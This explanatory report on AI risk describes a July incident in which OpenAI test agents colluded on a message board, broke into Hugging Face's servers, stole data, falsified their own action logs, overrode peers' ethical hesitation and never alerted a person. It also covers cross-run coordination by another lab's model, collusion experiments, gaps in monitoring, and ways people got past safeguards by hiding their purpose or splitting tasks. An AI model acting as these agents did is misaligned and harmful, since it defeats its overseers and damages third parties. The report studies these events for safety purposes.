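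The organisation often worked badly. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. Agents also interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to stop.

Wijk and colleagues believe the group still achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even with far more time. Other evidence is less clear. Anderson cites Anthropic research in which coordinated agents found about as many security flaws as separate agents that processed the same amount of text. Anderson thinks cooperation helps more in a real attack, because many agents can act before the defenders respond and can combine flaws found in different places.

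### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. For example, agents wanted to know what happened after one of them submitted its answer, but that agent would no longer be running to use the result. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs.

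Many of the agents thought they had little to lose by these sacrifices, because they had already seen the hidden code for their task and expected the scorer to disqualify them whatever they did. One of these agents still had a very large budget and hesitated to give it up. After others urged it on, it reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent promised to run an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. It apparently gave in when a peer argued that the result would save hundreds of others.

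However, the agent that first proposed testing what happened after submission decided against running its own experiment. It had prepared one, but deleted it minutes before submitting because it calculated that the likely benefit was too small to justify the risk to its task.

This behaviour is relevant to Karnofsky's question about indexical goals, which are goals that refer to the AI itself. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to produce information that only others could use. Yet agents usually shared what they found even when it didn't help with their own task, and some described this as altruistic. This is some evidence against purely indexical goals in these models, but it isn't strong, because OpenAI had trained them to work with other agents and they may have been sharing out of habit.

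### Did any agents refuse or report the attack?

Agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. One agent acknowledged the problem, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that called the activity malicious and did not take part. Another kept using its stolen access but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. When an agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, a second agent vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first complied. OpenAI found other agents that withdrew, and some that took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Neither Wijk and colleagues nor OpenAI report how many agents refused. Wijk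 and colleagues conclude that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did.

Encouragement from another agent could overcome such concerns. In one case described by OpenAI, an agent paused because it had no permission to harm real systems. Another agent gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the other agent had no more authority than it did.

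No agent is known to have reported the problem to a person. A search of about 1,300 transcripts, the records of individual agents' runs, found between three and six in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents decided that reporting was not their job, and others noted that there was no user to tell. None looked for another way to reach a person. Some instead raised their concerns on the message board, where the readers were the agents causing the problem.

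In the reporting model, a large group is safe because at least one agent will probably speak up. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 0.25% chance of reporting, the chance that none would report was only about 5%. None did, so each agent's real chance of reporting was probably lower than 0.25%, or their decisions were far from independent. Adding more agents like these would not have helped much.

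The result might have been different if reporting had been easy. The published accounts contain no mention of a reward for reporting or an obvious way to do it, so the incident is weak evidence of how agents would behave if they had clear instructions to report and somebody to report to.

### How the attack ended

No OpenAI safeguard is known to have stopped the attack. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the group's most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators think some outside process ended their runs, but do not know which one. The group had found little useful information about the scorer, and interest was fading. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

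By then agents had run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, taken credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Other agents later attacked OpenAI's own research systems. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the tests, and the next day it connected the tests to the break-in that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

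### What limits the conclusions?

OpenAI had left many of its usual safeguards off to measure what the models could do. The agents ran without its filters for dangerous hacking requests, the monitors that read a model's reasoning, or the standard instructions in its products. The incident therefore doesn't show a complete set of layers failing together.

OpenAI later found that using the instructions and software from its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise other systems during the test. It also says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI made them after studying the incident and using what it learned to improve its monitoring, so they are weaker evidence of how the safeguards would handle an attack nobody had seen before.

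The agents' training also makes the incident harder to interpret. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents and exchange information with them, and it believes this led to the unauthorised communication. In one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of such communication stayed about the same, but serious cases rose sharply. OpenAI says this model was in training while the earlier message board existed. The agents in July may have been repeating behaviour that training had rewarded, rather than working out for themselves that an alliance would benefit them. That is not very reassuring, since companies want agents that cooperate well.

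The deception was narrow too. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer. There was very little sign that they wanted to deceive people, though a false record can still mislead them.

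OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors receive, but Wijk and colleagues found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. These accounts are hard to reconcile, though they may refer to different logs.

The investigation was limited by its short schedule, its small staff and its reliance on an AI to check other AIs. Three people had six days at OpenAI's offices to study a huge amount of text, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators did not catch it lying to protect the agents, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

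OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators took no payment. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI has been less open about the evidence. A critic complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* that the company's technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning.

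### Which conditions for collusion were present?

The agents cooperated against their overseers' wishes and defeated the containment meant to keep them apart, so this was collusion. Five of Drexler's six conditions favoured it.

| Condition | What happened in July | Effect Drexler would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | About 1,200 used the board | Makes collusion harder |
| Effect of a defector | The attack continued when some agents refused | Makes it easier |
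| Similarity | About 95% ran on one model, and all had the same kind of task | Makes it easier |
| Communication | Any agent that found the board could use it | Makes it easier |
| Decisions | Agents interacted for days and could see what others reported | Makes it easier |
| Shared knowledge | Agents knew that many others were in the same position | Makes it easier |

This fits Drexler's argument reasonably well, since he claims only that some arrangements of AIs would resist collusion, and this arrangement was not one of them. But it is evidence against the hope that having many AIs is enough to prevent collusion.

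The incident also shows a weakness in the list, because its three conditions can change together. OpenAI had intended to prevent communication, and if it had succeeded, the agents could not have watched one another's progress or learned how many others were stuck. Instead, one unplanned channel, the message board, changed all three conditions. A developer who counts limited communication, hidden actions and restricted knowledge as three separate protections may have only one, because a single channel can make all three fail.

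Theories based on self-interest only partly explain the agents' behaviour. Unlike firms in a cartel, these agents gave help freely and did not seem to exploit the work of others. They also had little to gain from staying silent about the attack, and most seem never to have considered reporting it.

The incident showed that agents in separate runs could find each other and cooperate. It did not test whether an agent assigned to watch others would cover for them instead of raising an alarm, because none of these agents had that job. That kind of collusion would do the most damage to layered safeguards.

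### A second company's model

Like OpenAI's models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 has done this. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced findings about the model. According to Anderson, copies of Mythos 5 in separate test runs coordinated through public code repositories, and some used accounts that other agents had created. During the same testing, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project by pressuring its maintainer.

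Anderson considers this less serious than the Hugging Face incident, but it is harder to attribute to one company's training mistake. Team training could still be a shared cause. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably also trains its models to work in teams, though the company had not confirmed this. If that training explains most of the behaviour, developers have something specific to change. It would be more worrying if models had learned that recruiting other agents is a generally useful way to get things done.

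### What laboratory audits have found

Controlled tests of collusion are newer and less dramatic. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which reports tests of AI models for seven dangers, including collusion. The collusion tests studied groups of agents working together to commit fraud, which is a different problem from agents defeating checks on one another. The lab rated the other six risks but not collusion, because it did not think that risk could be judged from a model's abilities alone.

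*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would use a private channel to favour themselves over their teammates. Teams of agents discussed a job, such as dividing up software work, moving patients between hospitals or scheduling meetings, and then acted. In the main experiment, the researchers gave two agents a private channel and compared the results with those of teams that had only a public one. They tested 19 models, using ten random set-ups and running each twice.

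To detect collusion in what agents did, the researchers calculated each agent's regret. This is the difference between the reward it received and the best it could have received, given what everyone else chose. The pair's advantage is:

advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair

If the other agents miss out on an average of five points each and the pair on two, the pair's advantage is three. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 rate the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

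In one version, the pair had ordinary instructions to help the whole team, and in the other, the researchers told it to maximise its own combined reward. The table shows how many models changed when the researchers added the private channel.

| Change | Ordinary instructions | Told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| The pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| The collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

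Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude without being told to, but the count, 11 of 19 models, is weak support for this. If the channel had no effect and the results varied at random, each model would have about an even chance of showing some rise, and 11 or more would show one about a third of the time. The evidence that models collude when told to is much stronger, because 15 models showed a rise, and a count at least that high would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

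The researchers also could not fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra way to talk. Two colleagues who can discuss a schedule privately may get a better one without meaning to cheat anybody. Pairs with ordinary instructions did less harm to the team's overall results than pairs told to favour themselves.

The audit is more useful on how to detect collusion. The pairs that gained most were not the ones whose messages looked most suspicious. Some agents planned in writing to collude but didn't, while others gained an advantage without any obvious sign of collusion in their messages. A monitor that only reads conversations could therefore raise false alarms and miss real collusion. A monitor that only looks at results could also make both mistakes.

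How much damage agents did also depended on their position. In the hospital task, the researchers told some pairs to harm the whole team's results even if their own results suffered. On a scale from 0 to 1, the team's regret was 0.04–0.09 in normal operation and 0.16–0.30 when the pair included the agent that controlled shared supplies. Pairs of ordinary departments generally did less damage. A developer with limited resources for monitoring should start by monitoring agents that control something the others need.

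In these experiments, auditing the private channel significantly reduced collusion, as did checking agents' claims before others relied on them. Both are easier in a laboratory, where the researchers know which agents have a private channel, than they would have been in July, when the agents made their own.

These experiments have other limits. The agents usually made one round of decisions, most teams used copies of a single model, and the researchers did not measure whether the models recognised they were being tested. None of the agents could be punished for colluding or rewarded for exposing collusion.

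Agents do not always side with other AIs. Anderson describes how Anthropic gave Claude agents conflicting instructions about which programming language to use in a shared project. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some turned to increasingly aggressive sabotage. In a separate simulation of competing businesses, Claude agents lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels after Anthropic had trained them to resist hostile agents. These behaviours stopped when Anthropic removed that training and some related business training. Cooperation seems to depend heavily on agents' goals and training, which supports Drexler's view that developers can influence it.

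### How alarming was the Hugging Face incident?

Cotra, one of the three investigators, gives a much more alarming interpretation than their joint report does. Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating involved one agent that changed a test or looked up an answer. Compared with that, Cotra feels that the July incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover, which would begin with AIs taking over the company that built them.

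The next step in this scenario is a hidden group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company without permission. Cotra expects that frontier agents will probably be able to set one up within about six months of the report, or by roughly the end of February 2027. Such a group could recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control over the company's AI development. The six-month forecast covers only setting up the group, not a takeover. Cotra adds that later groups might hide much better, so there may not be another warning this clear.

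Anderson is more cautious about what the agents wanted. Their goal throughout was a modest one, to pass a test. Anderson sees this as misbehaviour that depended on the situation and spread between agents, not a plot by AIs with lasting aims of their own. The agents probably weren't well behaved to begin with, because they were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat.

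Anderson still expects future groups to be more ambitious. An agent with a larger goal needs more help, so it has more reason to recruit others. If overseers shut down the groups they notice, the ones left will tend to be persistent and well hidden.

OpenAI calls the incident a warning shot, but also an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. "Outlier" seems too reassuring, because agents had already built message boards in May and June and built another within about a day of the July restart. Another company's model also coordinated across test runs, and difficult tasks and persistent agents are common in ordinary work.

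Cotra's "halfway" is also hard to justify, because nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. There were far more agents and they cooperated far more than before, but their aims had hardly changed. The group was fragile. Most of the activity died down when its main coordinators stopped running, and the agents had no known plan for surviving a shutdown. But what they had learned could outlast them, since a later set of agents found the board after 13 July and adopted some of the same methods.

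The disagreement is mostly about whether agents would do for a lasting goal what these agents did for a test score. The July evidence cannot settle that, since these agents had no known goal beyond the test. Cotra is right that they had the skill to hide more than they did, but they made little effort to hide from people. The part of the forecast with the least evidence is the claim that agents able to hide from people would try to do so.

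## Why can a well-behaved AI still be misused?

Whether a well-behaved AI's work leads to harm often depends on what a person wants it for, and the AI usually has no evidence of that purpose beyond what the person says. Misuse does not require AI systems to hide anything or cooperate with one another.

### A purpose the model cannot see

A phishing e-mail tries to get someone to open a harmful link or attachment. It might mention a deadline and ask the reader to look at the attached plan, as many honest office e-mails do. The harm is in the attachment, which the sender never has to show to the AI that writes the message. A model could therefore guarantee that it never writes a phishing e-mail only by refusing to write e-mails at all.

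Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), computer scientists at Princeton, use this example in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that companies, researchers and lawmakers wrongly treat safety as something a developer can build into a model. Whether an answer does harm depends on the context in which somebody uses it, and an attacker decides how much of that context the model gets. The model therefore lacks the information needed to refuse the right requests, however well its developer trained it. They compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

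Narayanan and Kapoor mean misuse in which the model breaks none of its own rules, so a model that always followed its rules would be just as easy to misuse in this way. Developers might one day fix jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to break its rules, but that wouldn't prevent this kind of misuse.

They see the same pattern in biology. Information about dangerous organisms was already on the internet, and an attacker's harder problems are practical, such as getting materials and working with them safely. Most questions that come up along the way are ordinary bioengineering questions, so a model would have to refuse the whole subject to guarantee that it never helped an attacker. Disinformation doesn't even require false statements. Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media research which found that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false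 information did. A propagandist could ask a model for an accurate news summary and add the misleading part afterwards.

Computer security may be the hardest case, because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. The journalists Eduardo Baptista and Laurie Chen report that the Chinese company Z.ai designed the safeguards on its GLM-5.3 model to distinguish harmful activity from fixing bugs, teaching and authorised security testing. But an authorised tester and an intruder can type the same request, and the model has no reliable way to check whether the user has the system owner's permission.

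The argument is somewhat weaker for agents than it was for the chatbots of 2024, because the harmful part is visible to an agent that builds a fake bank page, writes the email and sends it. But a user can still give the agent just one of those tasks, or describe the whole job as a training exercise for staff. Greater intelligence is only a limited help, because malicious and legitimate users can make the same request.

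### When is a refusal worth what it costs?

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whoever asks for them, so a model should refuse to make them. They first listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception, then withdrew it after a reader pointed out that the model doesn't know whether the subject agreed. They still thought it worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, because losing the harmless ones would matter much less than losing all e-mails.

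A model often can't tell which requests in a category are harmful, but it can refuse the whole category. The developer then has to decide whether losing the harmless uses is acceptable. That loss is clearly unacceptable for e-mail, but probably acceptable for detailed help with nerve agents, which few people legitimately need. The choice is much harder for finding software flaws, because defenders need that help every day.

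In his reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe agrees with many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but objects to their blanket claim. He thinks some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that deciding which takes skill. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to refuse is not useless, only that the main defences against misuse must be elsewhere.

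A stronger reply is that a safeguard can be worth having even if some people get past it, because it makes misuse harder. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*. A developer has testers attack the safeguards and measures how much effort they need to get past them. The developer then puts that figure into a model of uplift, meaning how much more harm people could do with the AI than without it.

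Suppose 1,000 people consider using a chatbot for a serious crime. If 900 of them would give up after an hour, 90 after a week and 10 only after several months, a safeguard that takes two weeks to defeat stops 990. It could prevent much less than 99% of the harm, though, because the ten who remain are probably the most capable. It would also prevent less harm if people could get equally good help more easily elsewhere, for example from another model in an afternoon.

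### Where the argument stands in 2026

Developers have partly moved in Narayanan and Kapoor's direction. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, so the companies can judge those customers by more than what they type.

There is also better evidence that safeguards make attacks harder. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and more sophisticated attacks may succeed where these simple ones failed. The comparison is evidence that Anthropic's service is well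 defended, but it doesn't show that the Claude model itself is safe, because Anthropic surrounds its models with filters and monitoring.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 estimate of the danger from open-weight models has held up less well. They judged that such models added little cybersecurity risk, at least through automated searches for flaws. That may have been right for the models available then. But *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on the Firefox browser from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

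The hidden-purpose argument has held up better than that estimate, and nothing developers have built since 2024 lets a model verify what a stranger intends. Whether a dangerous model is open or closed may still matter, though. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves noted one advantage of closed models: a company can monitor how people use them and look back for signs of misuse.

### Why most alarms are false

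Monitoring can produce mostly false alarms even when the detector is accurate, because malicious requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of 10 million requests, the detector flags 95 of the 100 malicious ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one in 106 flagged requests is malicious, although the detector is right about 99.9% of all requests.

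In general, if b is the share of requests that are malicious, s the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged request is malicious is:

sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

The table shows how this changes when one of the numbers does.

| Change | Flags that are malicious |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 106 |
| The detector catches every malicious request | 1 in 101 |
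| False alarms fall from 0.1% to 0.01% | 1 in 12 |
| One request in 1,000 is malicious | 1 in 2 |

Catching more of the malicious requests hardly changes the result. A developer gains much more by reducing false alarms, or by focusing on places where malicious requests are more common, such as accounts that have already caused concern.

The false alarms may be tolerable if the service only refuses the requests that the detector flags. It would turn away one harmless request in 1,000, and most of those people could rephrase the question or look elsewhere. Banning or reporting people on the same evidence would be indefensible, because 99% of them would have been flagged by mistake.

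Human review gets expensive quickly. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, finding one malicious request takes almost nine hours. A service with a billion requests a day would need about 10,500 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Reviewers who have seen a hundred harmless requests in a row may also approve the next one without much thought.

Running a second check on whatever the first one flags can remove most false alarms, but shared errors weaken it, just as they weaken safeguards meant to catch each other's misses. If the second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent, it keeps 90 of the 95 malicious requests and only 10 of the 10,000 harmless ones, so nine in ten of the remaining flags are correct. But a harmless question that looks suspicious to one detector will often look suspicious to another. If the second check also flags half of those 10,000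 harmless requests, only one remaining flag in 56 is malicious.

False alarms also affect some users more than others. A person who asks about recipes may never trigger one, but a security researcher's ordinary work looks like an attack. Suppose each of a researcher's requests has an independent 5% chance of being wrongly flagged. Over 100 requests, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A rule that suspended accounts after a single flag would suspend nearly every active researcher.

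The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, could not finish a hacking test on it. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Joshua Saxe warns that tighter guardrails and sending security questions to weaker models affect how well start-ups and independent researchers can innovate for defenders. Some defenders already use open models, including Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

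Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much easier to judge an account than a single request, because an account may have hundreds of requests. Investigators can also work backwards from a real attack. A simple example supports their view. Suppose a weak warning sign appears in 20% of a malicious user's requests and 1% of a harmless user's. The sign is nearly useless for judging one request. But if staff flag only accounts that show it at least 10 times in 100 requests, they catch 99.8% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flag about one harmless account in 13 million.

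Real accounts would be harder to tell apart than this calculation suggests. It assumes that a harmless user's odd requests occur at random, but half of a security teacher's requests might show the warning sign. The calculation also fails if the attacker spreads the work over many accounts.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

A failure rate that sounds tiny for one request can be large for a patient attacker. If each attempt has a chance p of getting past every layer, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

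1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1%, the attacker's chances grow like this:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Software can make thousands of attempts at little cost, so a company that allows unlimited attempts is relying on attackers to lose interest.

Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the attacker's account banned. If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, here 0.001, the chance of succeeding before the account is banned is p / (p + 0.05(1 − p)), or about 2%. The attacker still needs 1,000 attempts on average, but now also needs about 51 accounts. That is a serious obstacle if each account requires a passport or a company registration, but a minor one if each takes only a minute and a free e-mail address.

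Rate limits slow an attacker down. At 10 attempts a day, 1,000 attempts from one account take more than three months, which gives staff time to notice hundreds of refused requests from the same person. Each measure depends on the others, because an attacker with 100 accounts can make all 1,000 attempts in a day.

The attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, so the formula could understate or overstate an attacker's chances. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than it predicts. But a rate of 0.1% might mean that one attacker in 1,000 has a technique that always works and the rest have no chance, in which case repeated attempts wouldn't help the rest. Against weak safeguards, at least, repetition can be enough. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but testers got past the refusals by repeating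 the request a few times (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

### The general routes

Deliberate misuse can take four general routes, which people can combine.

| Route | Why the layers may miss it | What can still help |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the purpose | The request looks like a harmless one | Evidence about who is asking |
| Dividing the work | No single part looks harmful | Monitoring that connects requests over time |
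| Using an open-weight or stolen model | The developer's layers never see the requests | Defences outside the AI |
| Abusing legitimate access | The person has already passed the checks | Logs, and limits on each approved user |

Splitting a harmful plan into parts is harder to detect when the parts go to different companies. If somebody divides a plan among three companies' chatbots, each company could monitor its own customers perfectly and still see only a third of it. Researchers have shown that a person can misuse a combination of models even when each is safe by itself. They have also shown that determined attackers can defeat several filters stacked together, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did with small models.

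Identity checks offer little protection against people who abuse legitimate access. A check can confirm that someone works at a real laboratory, but not that they will stay honest or keep their account secure. It also can't help where a company has left out a layer of safeguards, as Anthropic did on its feedback platforms.

Customers might also use their access to copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The Decoder, a news site, reports that the US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of doing this with Anthropic's Fable to improve its own Kimi K3. Even if the allegation is true, training a commercial rival is different from planning an attack. But Moonshot releases its models' parameters, so people could end up using any copied abilities without any of the original's safeguards.

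Theft would have the same effect much faster. A thief who copied a closed model's parameters could run it on the day of its release without the company's filters, monitors or bans.

### How much time do safeguards on closed models buy?

Safeguards on a closed model protect against misuse of an ability only while people can't get the same ability from an open model. AISI explains that monitoring, filters and bans require control over who uses a model, which the developer gives up by publishing the model's parameters. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but anyone with the parameters can often undo that training easily. The developer also can't recall copies of the model.

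Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on what people measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had a given score on a general index to the day the parameters of an open model with the same score became public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists comparisons based on Epoch's own indexes. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete, and AISI tests hacking skills.

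| Ability | Estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General | Raschka, December 2026 | 64 days at release for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 175 for Amazon Ergo |
| General | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Length of tasks | Mozilla, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Hacking | AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Raschka's figures also show that the lag grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the first closed model at its level when Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November. It was still the best open model on 3 December, by which time the lag had grown to 93 days.

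The lag in hacking ability matters more for misuse than the lag in general ability. AISI measured the hacking lag at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and it narrowed in 2026. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the lag had stayed about the same since July. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well in three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, which puts the lag at roughly five months.

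A model can be close behind the best models in general but much further behind in hacking. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at release by Raschka's measure. In a simulated 32-step attack, however, it reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison, put it at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train their models on questions like those in a public test, so the private results may be more accurate.

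Suppose open models trail closed ones by five months, and a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January. Its safeguards can keep that ability from most attackers until June, when an open model catches up. After that, even perfect safeguards on the closed model will not stop anyone who can run the open one. Safeguards on closed models therefore only delay access to each ability, but they remain worth having if closed models keep improving, because they still protect the most recent five months of progress.

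The delay is useful only if defenders get access first and act on it. Fasano and colleagues say Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview for this reason, and that trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. About five months later, GLM-5.3 had similar abilities. Finding a weakness doesn't protect users until they install the repair, and the Firefox experiment suggests that publishing a repair can help attackers before then.

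Some attackers will have to wait longer than the lag suggests, because a very large open model needs expensive hardware. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match the frontier. Attackers can rent computing instead, and the price is not much of an obstacle. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Narayanan and Kapoor want anyone who hosts an open or closed model for others to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. That would restore some layers of protection against attackers who rent, but not against those who own the hardware.

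The developer of an open model can also remove a dangerous ability before release. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced that model's ability to write working attacks on software. This safeguard is in the model itself and might last longer than a trained refusal, because there is less ability left to unlock. The reduction doesn't seem to have made the model weak at hacking, since it still matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

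Defences at the point of attack remain useful even when open models become as capable as closed ones. For example, an e-mail scanner can block a harmful link whichever model wrote the message.

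## How much harm has misuse done, and could it be catastrophic?

People have used AI to steal government secrets, extort companies, spy on dissidents and deceive users of dating apps. No terrorist or criminal is publicly known to have used AI to cause mass deaths. Whether that could happen depends on how much AI adds to what attackers can already do, and on what other obstacles they face.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

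In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' computers. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which it calls GTG-1002. The group went after roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded.

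People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Anthropic estimates that teams of Claude agents did 80–90% of the practical work, which included exploring networks, finding weaknesses, collecting passwords and sorting the stolen data by its value to a spy. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing an attack, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. At the busiest times, the agents made several requests per second, faster than anyone could have made them by hand.

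Claude's safety training did not stop the hackers, who hid their purpose and divided the work, two of the general routes to misuse. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and their software split each attack into tasks that looked routine on their own.

Monitoring eventually detected the attack because it had continued long enough for the overall pattern to become clear. Anthropic then spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying organisations the hackers had attacked. One layer caught what another had missed, as defence in depth is meant to ensure, but too late to prevent the successful break-ins. Anthropic does not say how long the group had been active before it was detected.

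Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic considers this unreliability an obstacle to fully automatic attacks.

Some outside experts doubted the account. Dan Tentler, who runs the security firm Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Other researchers complained that they could not check the story because Anthropic had published no technical traces of the attack, such as the addresses of the hackers' machines. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open models.

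The 80–90% figure is especially uncertain because Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. Any work the hackers did by hand or with other software would be missing from the total. The rest of the account has since become easier to believe. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen every type of attacker it investigated working in much the same way, and it published technical traces for many of the newer cases.

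### Break-ins and thefts in 2026

The newer cases are in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists four of the most serious hacking cases.

| Who used Claude | What they did | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian spies | Stole e-mails, identity records and drone technology, mainly from Ukraine and Europe | More than 20 organisations targeted |
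| Criminals thought to work with the ShinyHunters group | Stole data and demanded money to keep it private | Over a terabyte from one technology company alone |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Broke into companies and searched security products for unknown flaws | About 50 organisations targeted |
| One French-speaking activist | Attacked political parties, media and think tanks in Europe | About 140,000 records, some showing people's political opinions |

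The Russian operation shows how AI can weaken an established defence. When security companies learn to recognise malicious software, its makers normally have to spend time and money replacing it. This group's agents repeatedly tested its software against security products and rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it. Anthropic says that capable attackers could now, at least in theory, rebuild their software faster than defenders can respond. Microsoft had separately described part of the operation in July, so the evidence for this case does not come only from Anthropic.

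In one theft by the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login data for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. The criminals also stole a victim's API key, a kind of password that lets software use a paid AI service, and used the victim's account to run further attacks for about three weeks. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen keys. Checking customers' identities does little to prevent this, because the requests appear to come from a legitimate customer.

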